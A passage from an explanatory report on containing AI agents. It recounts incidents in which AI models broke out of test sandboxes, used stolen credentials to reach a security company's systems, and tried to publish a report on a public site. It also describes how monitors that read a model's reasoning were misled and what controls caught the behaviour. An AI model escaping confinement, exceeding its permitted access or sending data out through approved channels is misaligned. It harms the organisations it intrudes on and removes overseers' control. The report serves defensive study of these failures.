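| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Not yet analysed in the same depth |

Mythos 5's package was online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. By then, 15 real systems had run it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's systems. Removing the package prevented new downloads but couldn't undo any of this. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July hadn't noticed the intrusions, although the earliest of the first three incidents dated from April.

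Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it admits it had relied largely on isolation alone. Its new rules require testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation. A classifier now also blocks escape attempts before the tool call runs, then ends the task and alerts a person.

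Even a correctly configured sandbox can fail, so a second layer of protection is useful. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The incidents also show a weakness in checking a model's words. When Anthropic tested a new set of monitors on the records, those that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. New monitors that block actions in real time reliably caught this behaviour. Judging actions alone isn't enough either, since the classifier from Claude Code, which ignores the agent's explanations, would have blocked only two of the three main incidents.

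Telling the models that they were confined may have made matters worse. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but concluded in September that the models had also been reckless and had dismissed evidence that the systems were real. It now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if the sandbox turns out to be open.

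Staging, or holding actions for review, would have been a poor substitute for isolation in these tests. It could have kept the package off PyPI until someone reviewed it, but holding every request would have stopped the exercise because the model needed the responses to continue. Isolating the model by blocking internet access would have left the fictional network usable.

### Disclosure through a permitted channel

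Confinement is weakest when an agent sends the wrong information through a channel it needs for its work. The bicycle shop has to let its agent email customers. If the agent emails one customer's home address to another, confinement won't block it, because the tool and the recipient are both permitted and the network traffic is ordinary email. The shop can restore the file and the booking, but it can't undo the disclosure once the recipient has read the address.

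Anthropic's guide to secure deployment warns that an agent with broad credentials for an approved website may also be able to send data out through it. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The Claude Code classifier blocked the attempt, but network isolation would not have blocked it if the team had approved the site for its normal work. The classifier now checks whether the destination is public or private before the agent sends code to such a site.

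The surest protection is to keep private data away from an agent that doesn't need it. An agent rescheduling a repair needs the booking and one email address, not the whole customer file. When the agent does need private data, software can check where each part of an outgoing message came from, as Cordon does.
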